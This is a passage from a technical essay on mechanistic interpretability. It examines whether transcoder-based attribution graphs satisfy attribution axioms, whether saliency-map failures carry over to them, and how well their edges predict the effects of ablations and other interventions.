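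Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that gradients can miss a real effect. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at the input is zero and gradient times input assigns x an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope between baseline and input, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying that average of 1/2 by the change in input, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1. The Shapley value is also 1, because x is the only input and so receives the whole change in output.

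The same thing can happen between features. Suppose an embedding contributes 1 directly to a logit and also contributes 1 to a feature u, which has a weight of −1 to that logit. A source s has activation 2 and a weight of −1 to u. With s present, u has a preactivation of 1 − 2 = −1 and stays off, so the logit is 1. Without s, u has activation 1 and the logit drops to 0. The logit therefore depends on s, but the graph attributes all of it to the embedding and none to s. Adding u to the graph as an inactive node would reveal the edge of −2 from s to u, but s would still get no credit for the logit because an inactive feature contributes nothing to it.

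Completeness implies sensitivity (a) only for the same baseline, and path sums are complete only against the baseline where every source, including the embedding, is zero. The logit is also 0 at that baseline, and the graph correctly divides the rise from 0 to 1. Removing s alone uses a different baseline, where the embedding is still present. Against that baseline, the logit changes by 1 but the credit for s is 0. A graph can therefore account for the logit exactly but be wrong about the effect of removing a single feature.

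In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features, which play the role of u. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for other such features by ablating active features and recording which inactive ones turn on. This search requires running interventions outside the graph.

### Why influence scores fail

Influence scores violate completeness because they discard sign and scale. In the example with f and g, the embedding's influence on the logit is 3.0/3.5 ≈ 0.86 and the error node's is 0.14. These sum to 1, but the logit is 2.

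Linearity fails because a logit y and its negative −y have identical influence scores, whereas the axiom requires opposite ones.

Influence scores can violate the other axioms. Consider a small network with two sources, s₁ and s₂, that both have activation 1. The weight from s₁ to the logit is 1. The weight from s₂ is 2, but s₂ also activates a feature that copies its value and has a weight of −1 to the logit. The logit is s₁ + 2s₂ − s₂ = s₁ + s₂, so the sources are interchangeable and their path sums are both 1. Their influence scores are 0.25 and 0.75, which violates symmetry. If the copying feature had a weight of −2 instead, s₂ would have no effect on the logit at any activation, but its influence would be 0.8, which violates sensitivity (b).

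### The completeness score is a different thing

"Completeness" is also the name of one of two scores that Ameisen and colleagues use to measure how much of a graph runs through features and embeddings instead of error nodes. This score has little to do with the axiom. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates the definitions of both scores.

- The *completeness score* takes the share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes and averages it over nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the logit.
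- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the logit that travels all the way from the embeddings without starting at an error node. It equals the total influence of the embeddings.

In the example with f and g, the error node supplies 14% of the input to f and nothing to g or the logit. The replacement score is 0.86. If the logit counts as a node with weight 1, the completeness score is (1 + 0.86 + 0.375)/2.375 ≈ 0.94, which is higher because nodes without error inputs raise the average. Both scores measure how much of the input comes from nodes a person can interpret. The axiom only requires the contributions to add up to the total, so it holds exactly, because the sum includes the error node's −0.4.

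For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a 10-million-feature CLT, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with PLTs of the same total size. The completeness scores are nearly equal because both graphs lose about a fifth of the input at a typical node. The PLT replacement score is lower because PLT paths are longer, so the losses accumulate over more steps. On the capital-city prompt, the average path length is 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. Using those lengths, a rough estimate of the share of input that survives is 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the PLTs. These estimates are close to the reported replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

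Higher scores do not always mean better reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues scored four kinds of CLT on the same 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model. Their design came first on both scores, with 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. The JumpReLU version came second on both, although it left 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, the most of the four. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features (452 per token, compared with 360), which gave influence more routes that avoid error nodes. Both scores also have the flaws of the influence scores they are calculated from. For example, two large error nodes that cancel each other out lower the scores as much as two that add up.

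Pruning breaks the completeness axiom because the remaining edges no longer sum to the preactivation. It also lowers the graph's scores because Ameisen and colleagues count dropped nodes as errors. On the acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.70 for the graph that default pruning cut to 55 nodes, compared with 0.87 for the version with 236 nodes.

### Two networks that compute the same function

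Sundararajan and colleagues derive implementation invariance from the chain rule. If an output depends on an input through an intermediate quantity, multiplying the derivatives of the two steps gives the same answer as differentiating the whole function directly. The intermediate quantity drops out, so gradients cannot depend on how the network is built. They illustrate violations by other methods with two small networks:

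- F = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- G = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

Networks F and G agree on every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. If we treat every ReLU as a feature, they also have the same signed path sums: 3 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and −1 for the bias. But their influence scores differ. The score for x₂ is 0.20 in F and 0.33 in G, only because the two networks subtract the constant 1 at different points.

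Path sums agree here because neither network has anything to freeze. Within the local replacement model, the sums equal gradient times input, and the chain rule applies as usual. But the stop-gradients on attention and normalization remove some of the original model's derivatives, and which ones they remove depends on how the model implements a computation.

An MLP neuron with the Swish activation function computes u · σ(u), where σ is the logistic function. An attention head computes the same function if it attends to two positions with scores u and 0 and copies the values u and 0 from them, because the first position's attention weight is σ(u). At u = 2, both output about 1.76, and the true derivative is 1.09. In the attention head, 0.88 of that derivative comes from the copied value and 0.21 from the change in attention.

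In the head's graph, the attention weight is constant and u gets a direct edge of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. In the neuron's graph, a transcoder might replace the neuron with a plain ReLU feature. That feature outputs 2 and an error node adds the remaining −0.24, so the input's credit is 2. Ordinary gradient times input would give 2.18 in both cases. The original models compute the same function, but their graphs have different nodes and give the same input different total credit.

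### Is invariance the right demand?

The argument for implementation invariance starts from the purpose of attribution, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe as assigning credit for the output to the inputs. That definition doesn't mention the network's internals. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so two training runs can produce different weights but the same function. If their attributions differ, a doctor using the model to read a scan would get a different explanation only because the weights were initialized differently.

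Implementation invariance is a poor fit for circuit analysis, which studies a network's internals. One program can multiply two numbers by looking up a stored table and another by adding repeatedly. If they always give the same answer, the axiom requires the same explanation for both, so that explanation cannot describe how either one works. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that attribution methods can be defined to depend on the implementation, and mechanistic interpretability needs such methods. The axiom also has no clear meaning for a graph's intermediate nodes, because two networks that compute the same function may share no internal features. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves state that their work does not address the logic a network uses.

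So it is reasonable for the attention head and the neuron to get different nodes, because they work differently. The difference between 1.76 and 2 is harder to defend, because it comes partly from the choice to hold attention weights constant and partly from the transcoder's error, and neither reflects how the two networks use u. I therefore think the axiom should apply to a graph's total credit for each input, but not to the graph's structure.

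A better requirement for the graph's structure is that it should not depend on the choice of dictionary. A network's weights are part of its mechanism, but researchers train the transcoder afterwards. Two dictionaries for the same model and prompt describe the same mechanism, so if their descriptions conflict, they cannot both be right. Such conflicts do occur. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in the PLT graph, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. The PLT graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT graph did not. None of the listed axioms can be used to determine which graph is closer to the original model's computation.

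Requiring identical graphs would be too strict, though. Doubling a feature's encoder and threshold and halving its decoder doubles its incoming edges without changing its contribution to later layers. Dictionaries also differ in how finely they divide concepts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. Two graphs that split "say during" into different features may still describe the same mechanism. It is more reasonable to require that the graphs match once similar features are merged, and that they give each token about the same total credit.

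A graph can satisfy completeness without tracing all of a logit back to the input tokens. Suppose an MLP adds 2.0 to a logit because of one token. With a good dictionary, the graph may attribute the full 2.0 to that token, but with a worse one it may attribute only 1.2 and leave 0.8 in an error node. The attributions sum exactly to the logit in both cases.

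## Do the known failures of saliency maps carry over to feature graphs?

A saliency map gives each input of a model, usually a pixel or a word, a score for how much it mattered to the output. Researchers often draw one as a heatmap over a photograph, hoping to see whether a classifier recognized a bird by its beak or by the branch behind it. The simplest map is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Other methods multiply that gradient by the pixel's value or, like integrated gradients, average it along a path from a baseline to the input. Starting in 2017, a series of papers documented ways these maps mislead.

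An edge in an attribution graph is computed as gradient times input, as in some saliency maps, but with features in place of pixels and some derivatives frozen. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives conditions under which gradient times input and three alternatives, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, are equivalent or approximate one another. The known failures of saliency maps are therefore worth checking for in attribution graphs.

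### Explanations that survive random weights

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps as they went. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

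Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomized, and its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

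The multiplication by the input explains this. Suppose three features have activations 10, 1 and 0.1, and weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.6 to a target. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.) Multiplying each activation by its weight gives edges of 5, −0.8 and 0.06. Random weights of −0.4, 0.7 and −0.9 would give −4, 0.7 and −0.09. Every sign flips, but the order by size stays the same, and the first feature's share of the unsigned input only moves from 85% to 84%. Influence scores use these unsigned shares, so they can have the same weakness, and so can the pruning that relies on them. Sparsity makes it worse, because an inactive feature gets no edge whatever its weights are. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect with handwritten digits, where the black background has the value zero.

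In a graph, the result of randomization also depends on the dictionary. If someone randomized a model's MLPs but kept the old transcoders, the reconstructions would be very poor and the error nodes would carry most of the MLP output. The replacement score would fall sharply, making the problem easy to notice. Retraining the dictionary on the random model could remove this warning. Heap and colleagues (2025) showed that sparse autoencoders can have similar standard reconstruction metrics and automated interpretability scores on randomly initialized and trained transformers, according to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). A likely reason is that a random transformer still gives each word its own vector and carries it up the residual stream. A dictionary could then find a feature for "Digital" in a network that has learned nothing about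 acronyms.

Readable features are therefore weak evidence that a graph describes a learned computation. However, the result is about feature dictionaries, and it does not show how much whole graphs would differ between random and trained models.

Birardi and Paulo designed a control with this problem in mind, but they randomized the choice of features rather than the model. They sorted the features in graphs for Gemma 2 2B, an open model, into named groups. On prompts asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city, they suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another. The named groups redirected the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features matched for number and layer. For each pair they kept the best result from several variants and amplification strengths, but they ran a similar search for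 the random sets. Results varied by subject, and for the first names of painters the rates were 18.9% and 1.1%.

The same experiments are evidence against ranking features by influence. With Texas as the target, the named groups redirected 40 of 49 states. The features with the highest influence scores redirected at most 6, even though their total influence was greater, so the labels evidently contained information that the scores did not.

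*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of weight randomization depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The choice of examples matters for graphs too. A prompt whose answer repeats an earlier word would probably be a weak test, since even a random model carries word identities forward. A prompt that requires an intermediate step, such as going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, should separate trained and random models better.

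### A constant added to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that differ only in how they encode their input. Suppose a neuron has an input of 3, a weight of 0.5 and no bias, so the input contributes 1.5. If we add 2 to every input and lower the bias by 1, the input contributes 2.5 and the bias −1. The total is still 1.5 and the network behaves as before, but the input's contribution has grown by two thirds.

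"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compared two networks that gave the same outputs for the same handwritten digits, one taking pixels encoded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but gradient times input was not. For integrated gradients, the result depended on the baseline. The two networks' attributions differed when the baseline was a vector of zeros, but matched when it was a black image, because the black image's values shifted along with the data. When the shift was a checkered pattern instead of a uniform constant, the attributions differed with the black image too.

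Zero is a less arbitrary baseline for most features than for a pixel, because a dictionary that added 2 to a feature's activation on every token would incur a sparsity penalty on every token. This protection comes from the training objective rather than the attribution formula, and it is weaker for features that are active on nearly every token. If such a feature has an activation of 8 on a typical token and 8.5 on this one, a weight of 0.5 gives it an edge of 4.25, of which 4 is effectively a constant that could equally be part of the target's bias.

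No sparsity penalty constrains the embeddings. Some models, including GPT-2, add a position vector to each token's vector. Adding a constant vector to all the token vectors and subtracting it from all the position vectors leaves the residual stream unchanged, but changes how much attribution goes to the token and how much to its position. A graph avoids this ambiguity if it treats the sum of the two vectors as one node.

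### Tiny changes that redraw the explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for imperceptible changes to a photograph that would alter the saliency map but not the predicted label. They attacked 512 correctly classified images. In one case, the classifier still labeled the image a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck. Even random noise that changed each pixel by 8 units reduced the average overlap between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after to less than 30%. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

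These maps change because the function is curved. If the input changes by δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient is constant. In an image with many thousands of pixels, small changes that all push the gradient in the same direction can add up to a large change. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network rather than the maps. Each map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at its own image, but that sensitivity differs greatly between two nearly identical images.

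Text can't be changed invisibly the way an image can, so the closest analogue is a typo or a paraphrase. Because each feature has a gate, even a small change can alter the graph abruptly. If the change pushes a feature's preactivation just below the threshold, the feature's node and all its edges disappear.

That gate belongs to the transcoder. The MLP it approximates may have hardly changed its output, in which case the error node makes up the difference. A feature graph can therefore be less stable than the network it describes. This is worse than the problem with saliency maps, whose changes were at least faithful to the network.

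Evidence from real prompts supports the same conclusion. Ameisen and colleagues' twelve prompts ending in "during" shared no active feature, although the model gave the same answer to all of them. Birardi and Paulo also show why one prompt is a poor basis for naming a feature. On the Dallas prompt, one feature looked like a detector for the word "is". Across five related prompts, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so they named it "Say (capital)". Features that look different on single prompts may have the same role, so a fair stability test should group features before comparing graphs.

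*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two inputs carry almost the same information, models trained with different random seeds may rely on different ones, so a faithful ranking would have to change from model to model. This argument doesn't directly apply to an attribution graph, which explains one fixed model. But dictionaries trained with different seeds may divide correlated concepts differently, so the relevant test for graphs is whether they are stable across dictionary seeds.

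### Gradients that turn into noise

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, fed single numbers into untrained networks with 200 ReLU neurons per layer and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the plot looked like white noise.

The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network on which every neuron is active. On a typical input, half the neurons in each layer are active, and only half of those are also active on another typical input. The share of active paths that the two inputs have in common therefore halves with every layer, and the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L after L layers, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers. Residual connections slow the decay to (3/4)^L, or about 0.001 for 24 layers. If the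 network also uses batch normalization and scales down each layer's contribution by a factor β, the correlation falls only as 1/(β√L). Balduzzi and colleagues derived these results for networks at initialization and expect shattering to decrease during training.

An edge in an attribution graph can't shatter in this way, because the stop-gradients keep it from passing through any neurons. Gates return when we add up paths through several features, since each feature can switch off. On the capital-city prompt from the first section, the average path passed through about 1.3 intermediate features with a CLT and 2.7 with PLTs. If a rewording switched off each of these features with probability one half, roughly 41% of the CLT paths and 15% of the PLT paths would survive. This loss is real, but mild compared with the loss through 24 layers of neurons.

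This stability can make edge weights misrepresent the original model. That model computes through its neurons, and if its true sensitivity changes erratically from prompt to prompt, a smooth edge weight will not reflect those changes.

### Logits that move together

The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient. Since g can be any function, this can make the gradient of a single logit look like anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. In the altered network,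 heatmaps based on logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

Ordinary training does not add an arbitrary g, and logit gradients usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that they do because the logits also track how typical an image is of each class. How typical an image is of a class is still a different question from why the classifier preferred that class to another.

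The analogue in a language model is adding the same vector v to the output vector of every token. Suppose a feature with activation 2 has weights of 1.0 to the logit for token A and 0.4 to the logit for token B, so its edges are 2.0 and 0.8. If adding v lowers both weights by 1.5, the edges become −1.0 and −2.2. The feature now appears to suppress A, but the model's probabilities are unchanged on every prompt.

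The difference between the two edges is 1.2 in both cases, so we can remove the problem by tracing a logit difference, which the *circuit-tracer* library allows. Centring the target logit, by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, also works because v cancels out. A graph of an uncentred logit can still have the problem.

Even after centring, an edge does not measure an effect on probability. For example, suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens, and two of them, A and B, each have a probability of about one half. If a feature raises A's logit by 1 and B's by 2 and leaves the others alone, the average logit rises by 0.03, so A's centred logit rises by 0.97. But A's log-probability falls at an initial rate of 0.5, because B gains more. When a prompt has one serious competitor, the difference between the two logits is a more informative target than a centred logit. Srinivas and Fleuret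 recommend that perturbation tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits, and the same advice applies to ablating features.

### An impossibility theorem

The failures described so far concern particular methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask more generally whether a person can use an attribution to predict how the output would respond to a change in one input. A loan applicant, for example, might want to know whether a higher credit score would help. In their setup, the user sees the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses, such as that the output rises with the input or that it falls.

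The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the axiom from the previous section. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions. For any rule that the user might apply to such an attribution,

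specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right among models that fit the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right among models that fit the second. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and no rule can beat guessing in the worst case.

Two small networks show why. In each, a source with activation 2 is the only input and the baseline is 0.

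- In network P, the source has a weight of 0.5 to the logit, which is therefore 1.
- In network Q, the source has a weight of 1 to the logit and a weight of 1 to a ReLU feature with a bias of −1.5. That feature has activation 0.5 and a weight of −2 to the logit, which is again 2 − 1 = 1.

Both logits are 0 at the baseline, so every complete method gives the source an attribution of 1 in both networks. But raising the source by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.05 in P and lowers it by 0.1 in Q, so the attribution can't be used to distinguish the two networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a construction exists for any pair of local behaviours, provided the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of possible models contains the required piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

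The problem extends beyond contrived cases. For functions of the form ax^n − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, they show that a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under mild conditions on the baseline. They also trained networks on eight tabular and image datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data but not on images. In theory, the gradient answers the question for small enough changes.

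The theorem does not apply to a single edge, because the target's preactivation is linear in its sources in the local replacement model. Dividing the edge's value by the source's activation gives the weight, which correctly predicts the effect of any change in that source alone.

The theorem does not cover signed path sums either, because it requires the inputs alone to account for the change from the baseline. Path sums add up to the logit only if biases also count as sources. In network Q, the source's direct path contributes 2 and its path through the feature contributes −4, for a total of −2. The bias contributes the remaining 3. The source's path sum is 1 in P, and in both networks its sign correctly predicts the effect of a small increase in the source. But in Q, the path sum of −2 wrongly suggests that removing the source would raise the logit by 2, when removal actually lowers it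 from 1 to 0. A complete attribution gets the removal right but the small change wrong.

Someone with all the weights and gates can change the source and run the local replacement model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend essentially the same approach, querying the model many times once the question is well defined. Rerunning the model requires the thresholds and inactive features that a pruned diagram leaves out.

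None of this knowledge extends to the original model's MLPs. For a fixed dictionary, an MLP affects the graph only through its activations on the prompt, because the stop-gradients discard its slopes. Suppose two MLPs both output 2.0 on the prompt, but one has a slope of 1 there and the other has a slope of −1. If the transcoder outputs 1.7, the error node is 0.3 in both cases and the graphs are identical, even though the original MLPs would respond to a small change in input in opposite directions. This is the same argument as the theorem's, applied to the graph instead of the attribution.

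The transcoder's fit on other text makes some of these alternatives implausible. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 16 billion tokens. A transcoder that predicts an MLP's output well on many similar inputs probably has roughly the right slope. But that evidence comes from outside the graph, and the only direct check is to intervene on the original model.

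*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also warns that giving each input its own score fails even for very simple functions when a single group of inputs is correlated, and it proposes scoring groups instead. Supernodes are groups too, but if a supernode's edge is only the sum of its members' edges, it adds no information beyond those edges.

| Failure of saliency maps | Analogue in a feature graph | Evidence | Verdict |
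|---|---|---|---|
| Maps survive random weights | Readable features and high influence scores in an untrained model | Heap and colleagues' autoencoders; unsigned maps in Adebayo and colleagues | Carries over to feature labels, and probably to influence scores; signed edges are better protected |
| A constant input shift changes the map | A constant moves between a source and a bias | Kindermans and colleagues; the sparsity penalty anchors zero | Mostly cured for sparse features, but not for features that are nearly always active |
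| Tiny input changes redraw the map | A paraphrase or a new dictionary seed changes the nodes | Twelve "during" prompts with no shared feature; abrupt gates | Carries over for single features; grouping may reduce it |
| Gradients become noise with depth | Weights change erratically between prompts | Edges pass through no neurons | Cured for edges; milder for long paths |
| Logit gradients change while probabilities do not | A shared vector changes every edge to the logits | The algebra of Srinivas and Fleuret | Cured by centring or logit differences; present for raw logits |
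| Complete, linear attributions do no better than guessing | Predicting an intervention from the graph | Bilodeau and colleagues; known weights and gates | Does not apply inside the local replacement model; a similar argument applies to the original model |

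## How well do the graph's numbers predict the effects of interventions?

An edge of 2.0 can be read as a prediction that removing the source from the original model will lower the target's input by 2.0. Researchers have tested such predictions by changing features inside running models. The graphs rank effects fairly well, especially within a few layers of the intervention, but they are much worse at predicting the size of an effect many layers later.

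### Where linear predictions go wrong

Let M(a) be a quantity in the model, such as a logit, written as a function of one activation vector a. An intervention changes a by δ. A linear prediction multiplies the slope at a by δ, and for a smooth function Taylor's theorem gives the part that this leaves out:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the remainder is at most L|δ|³/6, where L limits how quickly H changes between a and a + δ. For small changes the quadratic term dominates, so halving the intervention cuts the error to about a quarter. But an ablation removes an entire activation, which is often a large change.

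The normalization function from the second section, f = (2x₁ + x₂)/|x| at the point (3, 4), shows how a local approximation can mispredict an intervention. Setting the second coordinate to zero leaves f unchanged at 2, but the ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.48. Adding the quadratic term worsens the prediction to 0.56 because the remaining higher-order terms are large. Taking smaller steps and recomputing both terms at each one reduces the predicted rise to 0.19 with two steps and 0.04 with four.

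In the local replacement model, the errors come from gates instead. In the same section's gate example, a source contributes 1.6 to a target with preactivation 1.5 and threshold 1.

| Share of the source removed | Predicted activation | Actual activation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 100% | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Removing the whole source gives a smaller prediction error than removing half of it. So a weaker intervention doesn't always make the prediction more accurate, although it would if the function were smooth and the change were small enough.

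A test in the original model adds another source of error, because the graph describes a different model. The total error is the sum of two differences:

(effect in the original − effect in the local replacement model) + (effect in the local replacement model − effect predicted from the edges).

Gates cause the second difference. The first comes from the frozen quantities and the transcoders.

### Constrained patching

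Ablating a per-layer transcoder feature is simple because the feature writes to only one layer. A cross-layer feature writes to many, so subtracting its decoder vector at each layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice. For example, a feature might contribute 1.0 to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3 each, but layer 3 produces its 1.0 only because it reads the 1.0 from layer 2. Subtracting 1.0 at layer 2 brings the contribution at layer 3 to zero, and subtracting another 1.0 at layer 3 pushes it to −1.0. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.)

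Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching.

1. Run the model normally and record every MLP output.
2. Choose a range of layers and change the feature's contribution to the recorded outputs in that range.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these edited values, keep attention patterns frozen, and let the model compute the later layers itself.

In the example, the contributions at layers 2 and 3 both end at zero, as intended. But MLPs inside the range can't respond to the intervention, so the procedure blocks any effect that has to pass through them. On the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features raise the "DAG" logit mainly through other features in layers 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, the procedure blocks most of the "Analytics" features' effect on the logit.

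A second procedure, iterative patching, recomputes the features within the range, so it captures these knock-on effects. However, the repeated encoding and decoding can accumulate errors. The response within the range also comes from the transcoder, so it is weaker evidence about the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that their constrained patching experiments are nearly forced to confirm direct edges. If the patching range ends at the layer where the target reads its input, the change in that input is the source's decoder vectors multiplied by fixed weights, which is the same calculation that produced the edge. For example, if feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's logit, then suppressing A will lower B almost regardless of how the original MLPs work, so only the drops in C and the logit really test the graph.

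One such test used the prompt "36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. The graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted, and the last digit became 8, as it would if 9 were added to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which path the suppression would disrupt, but the doubled-digit explanation didn't reliably predict the new answer.

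### Ranking the effects of ablations

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the activations of the features downstream. Each edit covered the layer that the ablated feature reads from and the next two layers. They divided each downstream feature's change by its original activation, took the absolute value, and compared the result with the ablated feature's influence score on that feature. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72. In three example plots, few pairs had a large influence score but no effect, or a small score but a large effect.

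If the data follow a normal distribution after suitable rescaling, 0.72 means that when we pick two source–target pairs at random, the pair with the higher influence score has the larger effect about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes the scores useful for deciding which features to investigate first. But the scores have no sign or unit, so 0.72 doesn't measure how well they predict the direction or size of an effect. It also combines easy and hard cases. Targets inside the edited range can respond only to direct contributions, which the procedure nearly guarantees, while later targets also test knock-on effects.

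A related test measured how far each ablation moved the model's output probabilities. The feature's influence on the logits predicted this change best, followed by its direct edges to the logits, then its activation. Influence also counts paths with several steps, so those paths carry information about effects on the output.

*DifFRACT* ran a similar experiment on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. It used 86 graphs, each explaining a single feature in the model's image or text stream. In each graph, it chose the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated each one in the original model, and measured the change in the preactivations of the other 29. The rest of the model ran normally, so attention patterns could change.

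The Spearman correlation averaged 0.68 for image features, ranging from 0.35 to 0.90 across individual graphs, and 0.55 for text features, ranging from 0.32 to 0.73. By the same rough conversion, this means ordering two effects correctly about 74% of the time for image features and 69% for text features. The Pearson correlation, which depends more on the largest values, averaged 0.77 for image features and 0.74 for text features. The strongest effects therefore agree well with the predictions, but among weaker pairs with similar influence, the actual effects can differ by a factor of ten or more.

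The result is close to 0.72 despite the live attention, but the designs differ in ways that could raise or lower the correlation. *DifFRACT* tested only influential features, and it measured preactivations, which can't jump when a gate closes. The 86 graphs also came from its own case studies, so they are not an independent sample.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) built attribution graphs for an open language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and report validating the edge weights with interventions. The graphs' nodes are sparse-autoencoder features that describe the average activation over a whole conversation turn. Direct edges are a more demanding test in this design than in a transcoder graph because MLPs lie between the features of different layers, so a linear estimate can fail even for a single edge.

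### Comparing the two models directly

An influence score can rank effects well even if the replacement model gets their sizes wrong. Ameisen and colleagues tested for such errors by making the same change to the original 18-layer model and to the local replacement model. At a single token position, they either changed an upstream feature or added a vector to the residual stream, using a feature's encoder vector or a random one. They then subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones and compared the two differences at every later layer. They kept attention patterns frozen in both models.

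One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two changes averaged about 0.8, and the normalized squared error averaged about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the changes had the same length, the squared error divided by the squared length would be 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so these averages are consistent with the changes differing mainly in direction, not length.

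The two models then diverged. The direction of the replacement model's change got gradually worse with each layer, but the error in its size could become very large. If the replacement model's change still had a cosine of 0.8 with the original model's change but was three times as long, the normalized error would be 9 − 4.8 + 1 = 5.2, worse than the score of 1 for predicting no change at all.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations on ordinary text more accurately, but they were worse at predicting the sizes of interventions' effects and slightly worse at predicting their directions. Per-layer transcoders predicted directions about as accurately and had a lower squared error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest ones the error accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

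The frozen normalization denominators could explain the errors in size. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and an intervention adds a vector of length 60 at right angles to it. The new length is about 117, so the original model divides the added vector by 117. The replacement model still divides by 100, so it overstates the change by 17%. If errors of 17% compounded over ten layers, the predicted change would be almost five times too large.

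These measurements are compatible with the many successful experiments on individual graphs, because those experiments are much weaker tests. Ameisen and colleagues typically perturb several features at once, check only the direction of the effect, and report the layer range that gives the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test even if its numerical predictions are poor. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs' predictions are much finer than these interventions can check.

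### Pushing features past zero

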